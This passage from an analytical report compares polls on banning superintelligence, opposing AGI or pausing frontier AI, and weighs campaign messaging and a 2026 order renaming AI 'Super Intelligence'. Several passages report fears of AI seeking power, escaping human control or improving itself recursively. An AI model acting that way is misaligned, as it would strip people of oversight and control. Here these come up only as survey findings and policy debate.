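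Quinnipiac's September poll also found more people in favour of slowing down than of stopping, although 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems.

### The polls compared

Two of the sponsors have a stake in the results. ControlAI advocates the prohibitions it tested. The AI Policy Institute was founded to advocate oversight of AI, although its June report describes its research and polling as independent. Each found majority support for the policies it favours, using a question format that suited its case. ControlAI asked about prohibitions without offering an alternative, while the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as the alternative to a ban. CBS News and AP-NORC do not campaign on the issue.

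In the table, "none" means respondents did not have to choose between the policy and an alternative. Where there are two percentages, the first is for the listed policy.

| Date | Sponsor | Country | Target | Policy | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | AI Policy Institute (YouGov) | US | Superintelligence | Regulation aimed at preventing it | None | 63% in favour |
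| Jan 2025 | ControlAI (YouGov) | UK | Smarter-than-human AI | Ban | None | 60% in favour |
| Jan 2025 | ControlAI (YouGov) | UK | Superintelligence | Halt to quick development | None | 73% in favour |
| Jan 2025 | ControlAI (YouGov) | UK | AI systems | Proof of safety before release | None | 87% in favour |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | US | AI smarter than humans | No building until companies can show control | None | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
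| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | US | Most advanced models | Mandatory guardrails | No regulation | 78% to 8% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | US | AI more powerful than today's | Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% to 17% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | US | AI more powerful than today's | Temporary ban | Mandatory guardrails | 21% to 66% |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | US | Local data centres | Ban | Data centres without AI-specific rules | 57% to 21% |
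| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | US | Local data centres | Ban | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% to 47% |
| Sept 2026 | CBS News | US | AI development | Slowing | Stopping | Slow, but don't stop |
| Sept 2026 | AP-NORC | US | AI | Government keeps it under human control | None | About 8 in 10 call it extremely or very important |

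## What the polls imply for choosing a campaign target

Campaigners who want to stop dangerous AI disagree about what to target. Some oppose only superintelligence, some want to stop at AGI, and others want binding rules or a pause for frontier models. Polls give a fair idea of how many people would approve of each target, but are a much poorer guide to how many would act to support it.

### Opposing superintelligence

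The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*). The 30-word statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and control it, and there is "strong public buy-in".

One argument for targeting superintelligence is that it leaves useful AI alone. ControlAI writes in its *Campaign Statement*, "Many AI systems are benign. Superintelligent AI is not," and asks for a "surgical" bill. The Future of Life Institute likewise wants companies to build controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. This looks like good politics, because the most popular reason for developing Expert-level AI in the institute's survey was curing diseases, which a campaign against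 superintelligence doesn't have to argue with. Campaigners would still have to persuade the two-thirds who saw solving all major scientific challenges as a good reason to develop Superhuman AI.

Supporters also point to the strength of opposition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Hardin's press release that Americans don't want a race to superintelligence "and experts want to ban it". Signatures can't show what share of experts want a ban, but the survey does support him on public opposition, which is stronger for this target. In the survey, 30% said "never" to Superhuman AI, compared with 17% for Expert-level AI.

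The coalition is unusually broad. Signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and a papal adviser. The AI Safety Newsletter, from the Center for AI Safety, counted over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. ControlAI, which campaigns for the same target, reports support from more than 100 UK lawmakers.

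Part of that breadth may come from how much the statement leaves open. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, wants governments to prevent superintelligence "outright". Polls suggest that a demand for safety measures would be more popular than a ban. In ControlAI's UK survey, 87% wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release and 60% wanted a ban on smarter-than-human AI. But a campaign that asks for safety measures may get weaker ones than it wanted.

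The definition of superintelligence is also loose. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform "all humans" at most cognitive tasks, which could mean any individual human or all humanity working together. Nolan describes it as AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity. A system might pass the individual threshold well before the collective one, so a law based on the collective threshold could permit systems that many signatories want to stop. The choice of definition would therefore determine what the ban covers, though supporters can reply that legislators settle definitions after they agree on the aim.

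The main polls have asked about safety and control, but not about public buy-in, the statement's other condition. The institute's survey gives a rough idea of how hard that condition might be to meet. If scientists proved superhuman AI safe, and all of the 34% who had asked for proof accepted it, support would rise from 16% to half of adults. Another 30% had said "never". The statement does not define "strong" buy-in, and whether half the public is enough is a political question.

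### Opposing AGI or human-level AI

Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, has argued for drawing the line at AGI, before superintelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he defines AGI as AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says companies should not build systems with all three. Systems with one or two could still be powerful tools. He worries that AGI would quickly lead to superintelligence, because it could do the research needed to build its successors. A ban that covered only superintelligence might then come too late to enforce.

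Some people who signed the superintelligence statement also talk about AGI. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, said in the press release that AGI is a challenge for all of humanity. He said that developers must not release technology as capable as humans until they know it cannot escape human control.

Some people building advanced AI share part of Aguirre's concern. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. If this can begin when AI is at around human level, the danger starts before superintelligence exists.

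Public support seems only modestly lower for a campaign against AGI than for one against superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, opposition to Expert-level AI was only 7 points lower than to Superhuman AI, although a campaign against AGI would start with far fewer people who say "never". But the respondents had read a full description of each technology, which a campaign slogan about "AGI" would not provide.

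Even many specialists don't know what "AGI" stands for. In late 2024, the AI researcher leogao stopped 38 people at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, and asked them; 63% knew (*My hobby*, 2026). With so small a sample, the true figure for the conference could easily be 15 points higher or lower, but voters are unlikely to do better.

A ban on AGI could also sound like a ban on today's chatbots, because many people think human-level AI already exists. The AIMS survey found this in 2023. When the research firm Public First polled Americans for *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), 28% similarly said that an AI as smart as a human already existed. Over 40% thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, and they might understand "ban AGI" as a ban on conscious machines.

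A campaign could avoid much of this by naming the dangerous ability instead of the level of intelligence. In ControlAI's UK poll, a ban on AI that repeatedly improves itself was slightly more popular than a ban on smarter-than-human AI. A ban on self-improvement would address Aguirre's worry about timing without requiring anyone to agree on what AGI means. But self-improvement would also be hard to define, since AI companies already use AI to help write code and run experiments.

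### Regulating or pausing frontier AI

The AI Policy Institute favours binding standards for the most advanced models. The practical case for this target is that the models exist, so regulators can test them and legislators can describe them, for example by the computing power used to train them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above a threshold of training compute.

The US government already treats frontier models as a separate category. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for them, according to DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026). If the developer agrees, the government can examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release (Fortune, 2026). A campaign for binding standards could therefore ask Congress to make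 an existing process compulsory, whereas a campaign against superintelligence has no comparable process to build on.

Standards also have the best head-to-head result. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters preferred them to a temporary ban on stronger models by 66% to 21%. But the question was worded as if the standards would work, which many people who want a ban on superintelligence doubt.

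PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a pause on training the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. It argues for a broad target because nobody can reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. Developers allowed to continue up to a dangerous level could pass it before anyone notices. A limit based on existing models doesn't depend on noticing when that level is reached.

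The obvious objection to a pause on new training is that frontier models power products people use. A pause need not take those products away, but it would stop them from improving, and opponents could easily present it as a ban on AI. Public First's poll shows how unpopular a ban could be. Respondents could say that a policy should happen now, might become necessary later, or was a bad idea. Only 22% wanted a ban on new AI research now, and 35% called it a bad idea. In the same poll, 60% wanted companies to disclose details of their models and safety testing now, and 53% wanted the government to track data centres and advanced chips.

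The 22% figure is for a ban on all new AI research, which goes much further than PauseAI's proposal, so it doesn't measure support for a pause on frontier models. But support for a pause could be similarly low if voters confuse the two. The distinction also matters for safety standards, though less, because standards let companies keep releasing products.

Campaigners can choose more than one target. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Giella reports. Combining the two demands covers the danger PauseAI worries about and names the technology the public opposes most firmly. It also lets opponents attack the whole package through its least popular part.

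### How much people know

Public First's poll suggests that superintelligence was still an unfamiliar political issue in May 2024. Only 23% of Americans thought that trying to create it was a good idea, and 44% said they had not known that leading AI labs were trying to do so. Awareness has probably risen since, but the poll shows that people can oppose something without having known that anyone was doing it.

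Many people may already dislike the idea of superintelligence, so a campaign would mainly need to tell them that companies are pursuing it. ControlAI takes a similar approach with legislators. It says that most have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks, and that it has briefed more than 300 of them in four countries since November 2024.

But opinions that people form while answering a survey may not last. Of the same respondents, 47% thought superintelligence was likely to seek power for itself, 40% thought it was likely to try to destroy human civilisation, and only about 30% expected it to speed up economic growth radically. Yet just 22% put the chance of superintelligence causing human extinction within 100 years above 10%, 8 points fewer than said the same of climate change. People may find a frightening outcome plausible when a question describes it, then give it much less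 weight when they compare it with other dangers.

### Whether explanations persuade people

Noah Wilson ran a small pilot to test whether short explanations could increase concern about catastrophic risks from AI. He assigned 100 people in the US to read one of four texts. One covered expert opinion, another explained how AI might pursue goals too literally, and a third told a story about humans gradually losing control. The fourth, on superintelligence, used an analogy with a child who must choose adults to run a company. Participants read for about three minutes on average, then rated how much their concern and their support for federal regulation had changed.

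Of those who read about superintelligence, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of regulation. But each text had only 25 readers, so 52% is 13 people, and the margin of error would be about 20 points even for a random sample. Five of the 25 were Wilson's friends or family, and he recruited the other 20 through Prolific.

The design also makes persuasion look easier than it is. Wilson had no control group and didn't measure concern before the reading. Participants who had just read a warning about AI could easily guess what answer he hoped for, and nobody checked whether any change lasted a week. A better test would be to randomly give some people an unrelated text, ask everyone the same questions about AI, and ask again later.

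The pilot also couldn't show whether superintelligence is a better subject than the alternatives. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average scores, but the differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). Wilson reports an effect size of 0.228 for concern and mistakenly describes it as a moderate impact from reading. The statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much the four groups differed from one another, so it can't show how much reading changed anyone's mind.

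There is stronger evidence on which warnings people find compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the superintelligence statement came out. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (such as human extinction). Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Like other forced-choice questions, this avoids acquiescence.

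Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. The experiment did not test these explanations separately. It also had only three messages per theme, so one badly written message could drag down a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

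The ranking matters most for campaigns whose main argument is extinction. It isn't direct evidence against targeting superintelligence, because none of the themes was a policy and a campaign can oppose superintelligence for other reasons. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute lists economic displacement as the first concern and extinction as the last. A message about jobs may fit a campaign against AGI even better, since AI that matches skilled workers could replace them without being superhuman.

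Concern about jobs does not easily lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their work but often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. In the experiment, people chose the most compelling of four messages. Their choices rank the themes but don't show how many people any theme would persuade to act, for example by signing a petition.

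### Whether concern would change votes

An issue's salience is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the US and UK. Respondents considered war, unemployment, climate change and mental health more important problems than AI. Trippenbach and colleagues at the foundation argue that when an issue has low salience, lobbyists and institutions influence the outcome more than voters do.

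That survey is more than a year old, and AI has been in the news a great deal since. In the September 2026 Bryson Gillette survey, 58% of registered voters opposed building superintelligence. The headline on Mousicos's report about the survey suggested that the issue could affect votes in that year's midterm elections, but those voters may have cared more about prices or healthcare. Asking people directly whether AI would affect their vote doesn't fully solve this problem, because the question draws attention to AI and leaves out competing issues. A better test would show voters pairs of imaginary candidates who differ on several issues, then measure how much a candidate's position on superintelligence affects which one they choose.

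Support for a campaign target also has to hold up against opponents' arguments. YouGov's 2023 experiment found almost no effect when it added critics' objections to a question about a six-month pause, but those objections were general. Public First tested a more specific objection by asking whether the US should develop AI rapidly to stay at the technological frontier, or develop it responsibly, even if that meant going more slowly while countries such as China moved ahead. Respondents preferred rapid development by 43% to 35%.

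In the 2025 Fox News poll, by contrast, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development. Fox mentioned China only as a reason to go fast, and didn't tell respondents that being careful could mean losing the lead. The polls also differ in date, sample and answer options, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, a campaign should expect opponents to use Public First's wording.

Public First asked about AI development in general, and people might be willing to give up more to prevent superintelligence. ControlAI also answers the China argument by proposing that Canada negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that prohibits superintelligence everywhere. If that worked, no country would gain a lead by ignoring the ban. But voters would have to believe that China would comply, which may be harder than persuading them that superintelligence is dangerous.

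### When the government calls all AI "Super Intelligence"

A recent change in official language could make superintelligence a less precise target. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order that tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order applies to new official communications and leaves existing laws unchanged. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI to define Super Intelligence, so the term covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a film recommendation system.

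The legal meaning may change again. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Congress would have to pass any change to the statutes.

Politicians are already using the words in incompatible ways. Giella reports that Trump used the phrase "the enemy" for people who still say "artificial intelligence", while California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence. When Sanders calls for a ban on superintelligence, he means something much narrower than what federal agencies now call by almost the same name.

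People who have picked up the government's usage could think a question about banning superintelligence means banning all AI, including chatbots and medical software. That would probably reduce support, since few people in Public First's poll wanted to ban new AI research. The term could also become partisan. Some Republicans might defend "super intelligence" because Trump praises it, and some Democrats might turn against it for the same reason, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

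The new name doesn't seem to have caught on so far. *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026) reports that people in every state still search for "artificial intelligence" more than "super intelligence". But someone who never searches for "super intelligence" may still have heard the president use the term.

No published poll appears to have tested how the order has affected responses to the term. The Future of Life Institute's survey came a year before the order, and the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions came more than three months before it. A pollster could measure the effect by randomly assigning people to questions about a ban on "superintelligence" or on "AI smarter than humans", with and without a definition, and comparing the answers by party. Until someone does, it is safer to describe the technology in a question than to rely on its name.
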